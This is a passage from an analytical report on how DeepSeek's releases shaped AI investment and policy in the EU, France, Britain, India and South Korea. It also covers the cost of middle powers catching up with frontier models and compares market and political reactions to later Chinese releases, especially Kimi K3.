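Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked where the money would come from. EU officials declined several requests to discuss their progress in finding contributors, though a spokesperson said by email that the Champions had pledged their €150 billion. The Champions also declined to talk.

Critics who called the sum repackaged were right about the first EU money, but less so about the private pledge, which investors had only just made. But that pledge works out at €30 billion a year across a whole continent. Investors would surely have spent some of it on European AI anyway, and nobody published a way to tell how much.

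DeepSeek probably did not cause InvestAI. More than 60 companies could hardly have agreed on a joint pledge in the two weeks after Nvidia's fall. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the Commission had already announced seven smaller "AI factories", attached to public supercomputers, in December 2024, with €10 billion of support from the EU and member states. The Commission's economic strategy, the Competitiveness Compass, mentioned gigafactories on 29 January, only two days after Nvidia's fall, and officials would have needed longer than that to draft it. At about the same time, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave members of the European Parliament a long list of planned laws meant to regain ground in technology, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen defends European technological competitiveness in face of criticism*.

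The alarm over DeepSeek may have made the speech more urgent or the sum larger. But Stargate's $500 billion is more likely to have influenced the sum than DeepSeek, which was known for spending $6 million.

### The gigafactories by the end of 2026

By June 2025, companies and governments had responded to an informal call for ideas with 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to the European Commission. The EU then had to change the law that governs EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing body, and did so in January 2026. EuroHPC opened the formal tender on 30 July 2026, almost 18 months after von der Leyen's speech.

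By then the plan had grown to as many as seven sites and about €30 billion. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four sites would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and the other three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000.

The EU will not pay for the buildings. As Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains, private companies must finance each site, while the EU and national governments promise in advance to buy computing time on it. The EU's purchase can equal at most 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment, and the governments taking part must at least match it. The €30 billion follows quite closely from that cap. The EU hopes to contribute €5 billion in total, and

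€5 billion / 0.17 ≈ €29 billion.

National governments would add another €5 billion and private investors the remaining €20 billion.

So far the EU has committed only €1 billion of its €5 billion. The other €4 billion depends on its post-2027 budget, which it has yet to adopt. If the EU pays its maximum share of 17%, €1 billion supports about €5.9 billion of equipment. The Commission estimates that one gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion, so the committed money would cover the EU's full share of little more than one.

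Finding the national money has also taken time. Bids were due on 12 November. In October EuroHPC moved the date to 3 December, and the headline of Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributed the delay to a lack of offers. This is weak evidence that nobody was interested, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies often bid for large contracts at the last moment. On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for one of the tender's two lots again, to 4 February 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments.

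Governments and companies seem to want the sites. Eighteen member states signed up jointly for the tender (Agence Europe, *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*). Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain backed plans for the largest kind of site (Haeck, 2026, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*). In mid-November Nokia, Telia and three other companies announced they would bid together for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

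But at the start of December 2026 EuroHPC had not chosen any winners, so no gigafactory had a contract or an approved site, and none had been built. When it opened the tender, it planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026)). Even on that schedule, the sites would start running in the second half of 2028, more than three years after the speech in Paris.

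### Whether Europe needs that many chips

Some critics thought the aim itself was wrong. In March 2025 the French foreign-policy institute Ifri (2025) cited DeepSeek as a reason to question an economic model "based solely on the race for computational power". It wanted Europe to prioritise open innovation, and thought the competition was "far from being a zero-sum game". *Deep pockets, DeepSeek, and the EU’s digital drift*, from the think tank ECFR, accepted that Europe had to become a serious competitor but recommended investing in sustainable AI across various sectors.

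The strength of Ifri's argument depends on which DeepSeek chip count one uses. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. A large gigafactory would have about 49 times as many, which seems far more than anyone would need to repeat the feat. But it would have only twice the 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis estimated for DeepSeek's whole fleet, and it would have to serve researchers, public bodies and many companies at once. DeepSeek's experience therefore supports the plan rather better than its famous cost figure suggests.

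When the tender opened, Virkkunen defended the plan in ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, arguing that access to computing power on this scale was "a strategic necessity for Europe as AI development accelerates". Her argument is a good reply to Ifri if European developers are waiting for computing power. It is a weaker reply to Open Future, which doubts that European demand will be big enough, or of the kind that needs such large sites.

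The tender's rules partly support this doubt. Bidders may sign up large foreign cloud companies as main customers in the early years, and the services those companies sell from the sites may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Yet the EU justifies the gigafactories largely as sovereign AI, meaning AI models, chips or data centres under a state's control. Open Future points out that the customers big enough to make the sites profitable will probably include the American companies Europe wants to depend on less. Bidders who rely on a few large customers must, however, present a plan with a timetable for finding more European customers.

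Stan (2026) observed in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will also be American. The Commission hopes that steady demand from the gigafactories will encourage European companies to design and eventually make AI processors. That could happen, but the first sites will have to open long before then. For some years, therefore, the EU can expect at most to control where the computers are located and who may use some of their computing time.

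### OpenEuroLLM

On 3 February 2025, a week after the market fell, 20 European organisations announced OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open language models. The timing made it look like a reply to DeepSeek, which suited people calling for a European equivalent.

The OpenEuroLLM project predates the alarm over DeepSeek. The German technology site heise, in *OpenEuroLLM aims to make AI in EU more independent and diverse*, mentions tender documents from 2024 that gave a figure of €54 million over several years. The partners began work on 1 February 2025, according to LUMI, the supercomputing centre in Finland. That was twelve days after R1's release, too soon for anyone to have run an EU funding competition in between. The final budget was €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million, so DeepSeek does not appear to have increased the project's funding.

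Slator's *OpenEuroLLM, an ‘Open, Compliant, Diverse’ Series of Foundation Models* lists 11 universities, five companies and four supercomputing centres from nine countries as partners. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project with Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory that now belongs to the American chipmaker AMD. The other companies include Aleph Alpha of Germany and Daudet's LightOn.

OpenEuroLLM's budget of €37.4 million is about seven times the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported as the cost of training V3, but it has to cover years of work at 20 organisations. It is about one fortieth of the $1.6 billion that SemiAnalysis estimated for DeepSeek's servers.

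The partners also had a different aim, which was to build models that cover all the official languages of the EU and of countries that may join it, and that comply with the EU's AI Act (AIwire (2025)). A public project has much more reason to spend effort on Maltese than a company trying to match OpenAI at mathematics. The first models the partners released were small research models for comparing training data in different languages. Their scores give little idea of how good the final models will be, and comparing them with R1 would be unfair. Mistral's models and Apertus, a public model from Switzerland, are better tests of whether Europeans can build something like R1.

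### France and Britain

On 9 February 2025, the evening before the Paris summit opened, French president Emmanuel Macron said on television that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France over the coming years, a larger sum than OpenEuroLLM's. He called this the French equivalent of Stargate. The comparison is fair relative to population, since the United States has about five times as many people as France and a fifth of Stargate's $500 billion is $100 billion.

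Like the EU's €200 billion, this was mostly private or foreign money. The United Arab Emirates had agreed a few days earlier to finance a €30–50 billion data-centre campus, and the Canadian investment company Brookfield promised €20 billion. Together these made up about half the total or more. France's public investment bank offered around €10 billion, and much of the rest came from companies planning their own data centres.

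DeepSeek gave Macron a helpful argument because it suggested that the Americans could be caught. But it is unlikely to have produced the money, since deals of this size take months to negotiate and France had been preparing the summit since the previous year. R1 evidently didn't frighten the investors off, though it had frightened the owners of electricity companies in New York. Some French building plans have since moved ahead of the EU's. In July 2026, when EuroHPC was about to open its tender, the Marseille start-up Sesterce announced a building permit for an AI data centre at Alixan, according to a picture caption in Haeck's report.

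The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before R1 was released, so R1 cannot have caused it. In the plan, the government promised to increase the country's public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, thought people should make their own choices about using DeepSeek's chatbot, but warned that it had censorship built in and that the government had not had time to understand it fully.

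### Data-protection bans and inquiries

European regulators did act quickly because of DeepSeek. On 28 January Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it stored that data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this reply wholly inadequate, and on 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's stores.

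The Garante had done much the same to ChatGPT in spring 2023, so hostility to China does not explain the order very well. The regulator lifted the ChatGPT block after about a month, once OpenAI had made changes. DeepSeek was in a worse position because it denied that the rules covered it.

Regulators in Ireland, France and several other countries also sent the company questions. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, arguing that DeepSeek was sending Germans' data to China without the protection that EU law requires. In July the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from public administration over security concerns.

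The regulators' complaints, like the American device bans, did not apply to R1's published weights, so start-ups in Milan or Berlin could keep building products with the model while the authorities tried to get DeepSeek's app removed from app stores.

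## Whether DeepSeek put frontier AI within reach of middle powers

Officials in India and South Korea took DeepSeek's success as a sign that their own countries could build a first-rate model. Both are middle powers, meaning states with substantial economic and technical resources but far less AI capacity than the United States or China. The $5.576 million figure appealed to such countries, even though it covered only one training run.

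### Promises in New Delhi and Seoul

In the week of the market fall, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised DeepSeek for showing that a company could develop AI without massive investment (Priyadarshini, 2025, *India Applauds DeepSeek’s Affordable AI Breakthrough*). On 30 January he promised several Indian models within eight to ten months (Aryan, 2025, *India's foundation artificial intelligence model in 8-10 months*). Deccan Chronicle quoted him as saying India's model would be "capable of competing with the best models across the globe".

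The government called for proposals the same day, ten days after R1 came out. The call was more modest than the minister's remarks. IndiaAI, which runs the programme, asked for "state-of-the-art" models trained on Indian data, but it also allowed proposals for small models with particular uses. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* reports 67 proposals and access to 19,000 GPUs (the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI), including 13,000 H100s.

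India's cabinet had approved the money for all this in March 2024, before R1 was released, as part of the IndiaAI Mission, worth about $1.2 billion. Officials can hardly have lined up suppliers for 19,000 chips in ten days, either. DeepSeek probably affected the date of the call and the minister's confidence, but not the budget.

DeepSeek had a greater effect in South Korea. On 4 February the Democratic Party, then in opposition, held an emergency meeting on the "DeepSeek Shock". The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 5 Trillion Won Sought* reports that the head of AI research at the internet company Naver asked the government to speed up its plan to acquire 30,000 GPUs by 2030. That month the government brought the target forward to 2026, and companies told the science ministry that DeepSeek presented "both a crisis and opportunities", The Korea Times (2025) reported. Lim's *South Korea wants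 to stockpile 10,000 GPUs* (2025) reports that the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, suggested that competition was now between countries rather than companies.

On 20 February Choi's government declared that the AI race had entered "a new phase with the 'DeepSeek' wave". It announced the World Best LLM (large language model) project, as The Asia Business Daily's *Selecting a 'National Representative AI Team' to Develop World-Class AI Models* reports. In May a supplementary budget funded about 13,000 GPUs. In June the science ministry launched a competition to build a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

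South Korea's response is a clearer case of DeepSeek affecting policy than any of the large American or European programmes. Korean officials named the company, brought an existing target forward by four years and started a new initiative. DeepSeek was not the only cause, because a new president, Lee Jae-myung, took office in June with AI plans of his own.

### Adapting a published model

Vaishnaw and Choi spoke as if building a good model were a single achievement. It helps to separate adapting a model that somebody else has published, training one from scratch that comes close to the frontier, and staying there year after year. The costs are very different:

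| Achievement | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a published model | Stanford's s1, February 2025 | under $50 |
| Adapting a published model | R1's reasoning training | $294,000 |
| Training one model from scratch | DeepSeek V3, final run only | $5.6 million |
| Training one model from scratch | Motif 3, including experiments | about $15 million |
| Staying at the frontier | Anthropic's computing, July–September 2026 | nearly $10 billion |

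Stanford researchers built s1 by training an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 worked answers that a Google model had written. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. s1 did about as well on competition mathematics as an early version of o1. Other groups repeated DeepSeek's reasoning method on small models and simple puzzles for about $30. These figures exclude the cost of building the underlying models, which Alibaba had paid for.

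Governments and companies in middle powers used the same shortcut. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, an adapted Alibaba model. Its developers presented it as a match for much larger systems, but researchers at ETH Zurich found that some test problems overlapped with its training data, and that it trailed open models of similar size in a fairer comparison. In May 2025, Sarvam, the first start-up India chose to build a national model, published an adaptation of a model from the French company Mistral. It presented larger models of its own in February 2026, a little over a year after Vaishnaw's promise.

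Adapting an existing model is often enough for a country that wants a chatbot in its own languages. The Korean government wanted more from its contest, and in January 2026 it disqualified Naver, whose model used Alibaba components to process images and sound.

### Training one model close to the frontier

A rich country can certainly afford as much computing as DeepSeek used for V3. Switzerland did in 2025, when two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, all of them in use for every token, and learned from 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

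6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

almost twice V3's total. Apertus was nevertheless far worse than V3 at mathematics and programming. Its developers cared more about lawful training data and about covering a great many languages, so they had not simply failed to copy DeepSeek. But a government that buys the same amount of computing shouldn't expect the same model.

Mistral came closer with Large 3, which it released in December 2025, a year after DeepSeek's V3. It trained the model, which is almost exactly V3's size, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Large 3 entered the Chatbot Arena ranking in second place among open models without reasoning training.

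The best evidence for the optimists comes from South Korea. Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people, replaced Naver in the national contest early in 2026. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) estimates that Motif spent only about $15 million on computing for its Motif 3 model, including failed experiments. It had 768 Nvidia B200 chips. Each is about as powerful as 2.5 H100s, so together they were equivalent to roughly 1,900 H100s, slightly less than the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

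The independent tester Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an index. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the Korean scores:

| Developer | Score |
|---|---|
| Motif | 47 |
| Upstage | 37 |
| SK Telecom | 35 |
| LG AI Research | 31 |

Motif ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. Kan and colleagues add that it was comfortably ahead of the best American open models. They think a near-frontier model is "well within budget for every major nation state".

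That is probably right, but the $15 million leaves out salaries, and Motif may have tuned its model to well-known tests, as DeepSeek may have done with V4. Motif 3 also scored well below Kimi K3, the Chinese model that had come third on the same index a month earlier.

Motif was then eliminated. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert opinions for 35 and user tests for 25, and Motif came last with both the experts and the users. Its large lead on the international index translated into only 4 more benchmark points than the weakest team, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. The vice science minister explained that the model was less usable and less widely applicable than its rivals. Kan and colleagues call the decision baffling, partly because the user tests were not blind and may have favoured famous companies.

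Motif 3 had just outscored models from LG, one of the finalists, and SK Telecom, though it was less than half the size of either. Even so, LG's research chief told An and Seo (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, that small models alone could hardly close the gap with the global leaders, so LG had to build a much bigger model. LG may be right in the long run, because the leaders keep building bigger models too.

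### What it costs to keep up

Epoch AI concluded in February 2026 that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, though it warned that some estimates could be off by nearly a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at developers who are catching up and forecasts a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also estimates that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year.

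The cost of a frontier training run rises about 3.5-fold a year. Each year developers use five times as much computation, while better chips provide only 1.49 times as much computation per dollar (5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4).

These rates can carry DeepSeek's $5.6 million forward two years, from December 2024 to December 2026:

| Aim | Yearly change in cost | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Match V3 again, if the compute needed falls threefold a year | ÷ 4.5 | about $280,000 |
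| Match V3 again, if it falls tenfold a year | ÷ 15 | about $25,000 |
| Spend the same fraction of a frontier run as DeepSeek did | × 3.5 | about $69 million |

A university department could now afford to replicate V3, but the model is two years old and no longer impressive. A developer that wanted to be as close to the leaders as DeepSeek was with V3 would have to spend twelve times as much as DeepSeek did, and even more the following year.

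The same rates give a rough idea of how far behind a poorer developer will be. Let *g* be the yearly growth in the cost of a frontier run (3.5) and *h* the yearly fall in the cost of a fixed capability (4.5 in the slower case above). The leaders' run of *L* years ago cost *g*^*L* times less than their latest one, and repeating it today costs *h*^*L* times less again. If the leaders can spend *R* times as much as the follower, then (*gh*)^*L* = *R*, so

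*L* = ln *R* / ln(*gh*).

A follower with a tenth of the leaders' money would be about 10 months behind, and one with a hundredth would be about 20 months behind. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, these lags shrink to 7 and 14 months.

Chinese developers' actual lag is in the same range. Epoch AI found that their best models had trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The match between the formula and the actual lag is partly luck, since the rates are so uncertain and the formula ignores differences in skill. The formula also assumes that followers can learn the leaders' methods. Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent savings came from better training data rather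 than better algorithms, and some of that data may come from the leaders' models.

The lag also grows if the follower's budget stays fixed. The leaders' advantage *R* then increases 3.5-fold a year, and the follower falls another four to six months behind annually. In practice the gap would not widen smoothly. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others gradually learn to copy it. A government that assesses the gap just before the next jump will be too optimistic, and R1 arrived when copying was especially quick.

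Very small developers may gain less from these efficiency improvements than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 91% of the efficiency gains it measured to the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help much more in large training runs than in small ones. This matters more for a university laboratory than for a national project, because even V3's training run was larger than the scale at which the paper measured those gains.

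The South Korean government learned within about a year that frontier AI was becoming more expensive. By autumn 2026 its 95% target had become much harder to reach, and officials cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos as evidence of how fast the leaders were moving. The government will keep the contest going but start a separate frontier programme in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

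That is ten times the contest's budget of about $350 million. It is also roughly what Anthropic spends on computing in a month, based on the estimate of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Korea because Anthropic's bill covers serving customers as well as research, though those customers also help pay it. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) quotes the Korean lawmaker Han Dong-hoon, who complained that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy". He had a point, since information on the growth of frontier training costs was publicly available in June 2025.

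### DeepSeek's advantages and China's shortage of chips

DeepSeek's own resources make it a misleading model for a poorer country:

| | Chips | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, early 2025 | about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, on an outside estimate | about 150 researchers and engineers | a parent fund managing a reported $8 billion |
| Motif, August 2026 | 768 B200s | fewer than 30 | $17 million raised |
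| Korea's three finalists, late 2026 | about 1,000 B200s from the state | teams led by two large companies and a start-up | shares of a $350 million budget |
| India's public pool, May 2025 | over 34,000 GPUs | many start-ups and researchers | a $1.2 billion programme |

People are evidently not the main obstacle for middle powers, since Deloitte (2025) puts DeepSeek's staff at 150, a small number for any country with good universities. Money isn't the main obstacle either, at DeepSeek's scale. India's pool of more than 34,000 GPUs (Digital India, *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*, 2025) was comparable in size to DeepSeek's estimated fleet, but India had to divide its chips among many users with different aims, while DeepSeek could use its own for one research programme.

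China has far more of all these things than any middle power, and it is still short of computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimate that the site has about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

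This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives Colossus 2 a larger capacity, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would make the share nearer 5%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of the Chinese site so far at $6.4 billion, almost twice the budget of Korea's planned frontier programme. Horinger should reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Meta expects to have a site with 3.7 million by then, so Horinger's capacity would fall to less than 4% of the largest site's.

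One site is a poor measure of a country, and two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, but total production gives a similar impression. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at a data centre of its own, but only to run its models for users, not to train them (TechNode, 2026).

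South Korea doesn't share China's shortage of chips, because it can buy from Nvidia. In July 2026 it announced $919 billion of investment in data centres, with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity due by 2029. The largest single site today uses about one gigawatt. If Korea builds even half the planned capacity, it will have more computing power than DeepSeek has ever had. Kan and colleagues think the schedule is achievable but expect much of the capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. The chips will also be American, so Washington could block their export. Few other middle powers are planning anything comparable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) described Britain, Germany and Japan, all once strong in supercomputing, as marginal in AI.

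### Whether a middle power would trade frontier AI for access

Progress at other laboratories supports the case that DeepSeek changed what middle powers can do. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that some Chinese laboratories began serious work only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to come close to the best open models. Motif did something similar outside China with a tiny staff. According to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, Kimi K3's developer was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources, and copying from American models had contributed relatively little.

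However, no middle power has trained a frontier model, and the cost of trying rises every year. A well-run national project can probably get within a year or two of the leaders. It could have done so without R1, though DeepSeek's published methods made it easier. Staying at the frontier requires a business with enormous revenue or a government willing to spend as much, so DeepSeek made second-best models much more widely available but did little to widen access to the best ones.

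A middle power might therefore accept a bargain in which it agrees not to build frontier models and a leading country guarantees its people access to them. On cost alone this looks attractive, because the state would be giving up a race it would probably lose. DeepSeek made the bargain less appealing by persuading ministers that their countries could win. Korea's experience has since weakened that belief, but the Korean government responded by planning to spend more.

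Guaranteeing access is now the harder part. In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos, which strengthened the case for national models around the world, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls*. The restriction was temporary, but a country whose hospitals or banks relied on such a model could not have known that at the time. Countries can download Chinese models without American permission, but the developers may stop publishing them, and some already attach conditions. For example, any company that earns over $20 million a year from selling access to models must negotiate with Kimi K3's developer before offering that model.

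A government that doubted the guarantee would want its own chips and a model a year or two behind the frontier as a fallback, and it could afford both. Middle powers would lose little under an agreement that let them keep such models and required them to give up only the largest training runs, and they would accept it much more readily than a ban on national models. But the fallback might be hard to maintain. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects Korean companies and public bodies to prefer a frontier model whenever one is available, which would leave the national model with few users.

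An older model also wouldn't meet every need. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wants a frontier programme partly to defend against cyberattacks, and a two-year-old model may be little help against attackers with a new one. He also fears the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could become "far wider than it is today". If he is right, guaranteed access to frontier AI would help a middle power more than almost any model it could build itself, though the wider gap would also make a failed guarantee more damaging.

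## Why some Chinese releases caused alarm and others did not

The low training cost that encouraged ministers in New Delhi and Seoul had attracted little attention when DeepSeek first published it with V3. Chinese companies have released many strong models since then, and most of those caused little alarm either. Six of the best-known releases make a rough natural experiment (prices are per million tokens of output):

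| Model | Released | Lag behind the best US models | Cost or price | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 7–10 months | $5.576 million claimed for the training run | at release |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | about 4 months | $2.19, against $60 for o1 | at release |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | about 7 months | low price | at release |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | 8 months | $0.87 by July | at release |
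| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months | $4.40 | at release |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4–6 months | $15, against $50 for Claude Fable 5 | 11 days later |

| Model | Markets | Washington | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | no notable fall | no notable response | the day after Christmas |
| R1 | Nvidia −17% in a day | speeches, bills, device bans | the day of Trump's inauguration |
| K2 | no notable fall | no notable response | shortly before the US AI Action Plan |
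| V4 | milder than for R1 | accusations of AI theft that month | after months of waiting |
| GLM-5.2 | chip shares at a record six days later | a government evaluation | days after Washington restricted Anthropic's best models |
| K3 | TSMC −7%, Nvidia about −1% | accusations, threats of sanctions, talk of a ban | during a long fall in chip shares |

The lag estimates come from different sources, so a difference of a month or two between them means little. Dario Amodei estimated the lag for V3, and US government testers at CAISI estimated it for V4. CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, about as capable as a model that OpenAI had released six months earlier. The figure for K2 is Epoch AI's average for Chinese models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that K3's lag was at least four months and most likely six.

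All six models have open weights, so openness can't explain why only R1 and K3 caused great alarm.

DeepSeek's V4 caused less of a stir than R1. Siegler had written in January 2026 that V4 was due within weeks, and that Alibaba and Moonshot had released models that week to get ahead of it. By then DeepSeek's app had dropped out of the top 500 in Apple's US store. When V4 arrived in April, CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested so far, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, but markets reacted less than they had to R1. The White House was accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping over it (PBS).

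### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, announced K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3, which made it the largest model with open weights. Within a day it ranked first in "front-end" coding, building the parts of a website or app that users see. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* that the chief executive of Arena, which compiles the ranking, said K3 might be the biggest release of the year.

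Moonshot AI was more modest in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), conceding that the model "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the difference. K3 came first in two of the announcement's eight coding tests, Sol in two and Fable in four.

A week later the British and American governments published a joint test of K3's hacking abilities, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On another test, the best American models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and K3's own safeguards did not stop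 it from trying.

Share prices fell sharply that week. On Friday 17 July, shares in the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell 7% despite a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, and shares in SoftBank, which investors treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9%. Nvidia was down 1.2% in the early afternoon in New York. Gordon (2026) lists these losses in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* but notes that chip shares were already falling.

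In fact most of July's fall in chip shares came before K3. Van Doorn (2026), in *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July*, reports that the Philadelphia chip index fell 1.6% that Friday and was then down 18.2% for the month. Chip shares had also fallen 4.3% on Thursday, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026). If both reports describe the same index, then before those two days it stood at

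(1 − 0.182) / [(1 − 0.043) × (1 − 0.016)] ≈ 0.87

of its level at the end of June. It had therefore lost about 13% before anyone could react to K3. A third of that loss came on 7 July, when investors were disappointed by Samsung's results (Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks as AI worries hit chipmakers* (2026)). Vlastelica (2026), in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*, attributes much of the month's turmoil to doubts about AI spending, and gives cheap open models as a further reason. Nvidia ended July higher than it began.

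Demand in the first 48 hours brought Moonshot's computers close to their limit, and the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions, TechNode (2026) reported. This shortage is better evidence about American chip controls than the coding ranking is, because Moonshot could train a model near the frontier but could not serve everyone who wanted it. Chan explained in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights gets around the shortage by letting other companies run the model on their own chips. Moonshot published them on 27 July, but few people can run K3 at home because Moonshot recommends a system of at least 64 AI chips.

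### Sacks, Kratsios and the argument over a ban

David Sacks, who had given up the title of AI czar but still advised Trump, called K3 "concerning" the day after its release. He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that he had argued for the same policies for years, and that Anthropic had proposed five weeks earlier to let the government block unsafe models.

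K3 is poor evidence for his argument. American companies still had the best models, and data-centre bans and approval rules that agencies were only starting to push for could hardly have slowed the models K3 was competing with. Gary Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, also denies that regulation explains China's gains. As with R1, people cited K3 in support of what they already wanted. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose"* that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy.

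Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took a different line on 22 July, writing that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He also wrote that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". China's embassy called his comments "entirely unfounded" (The Standard). Kratsios published no evidence with the post. How Moonshot got access to the chips matters because the rules at the time did not clearly forbid a Chinese company from renting advanced chips abroad. According to Schwartz, in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, the Commerce Department opened a formal investigation into whether companies such as Moonshot were getting advanced chips.

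Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly contributed to K3 but was far from the only factor. He also repeats a suggestion that K3 is weak at hacking because it learned partly from Fable, which refuses many hacking tasks. That explanation fits the government tests, but the weakness could also mean that K3 reasons less well on hard problems.

Some officials wanted to go further and keep Chinese models out of the United States. They had wanted this since 2025, when the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would in effect cut off American access without a licence. The Decoder reports that advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked those efforts, and that K3 and staff changes in the White House gave supporters of the restrictions new influence. A month before K3, the administration had held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more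 than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, although an interagency panel had approved the move (Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

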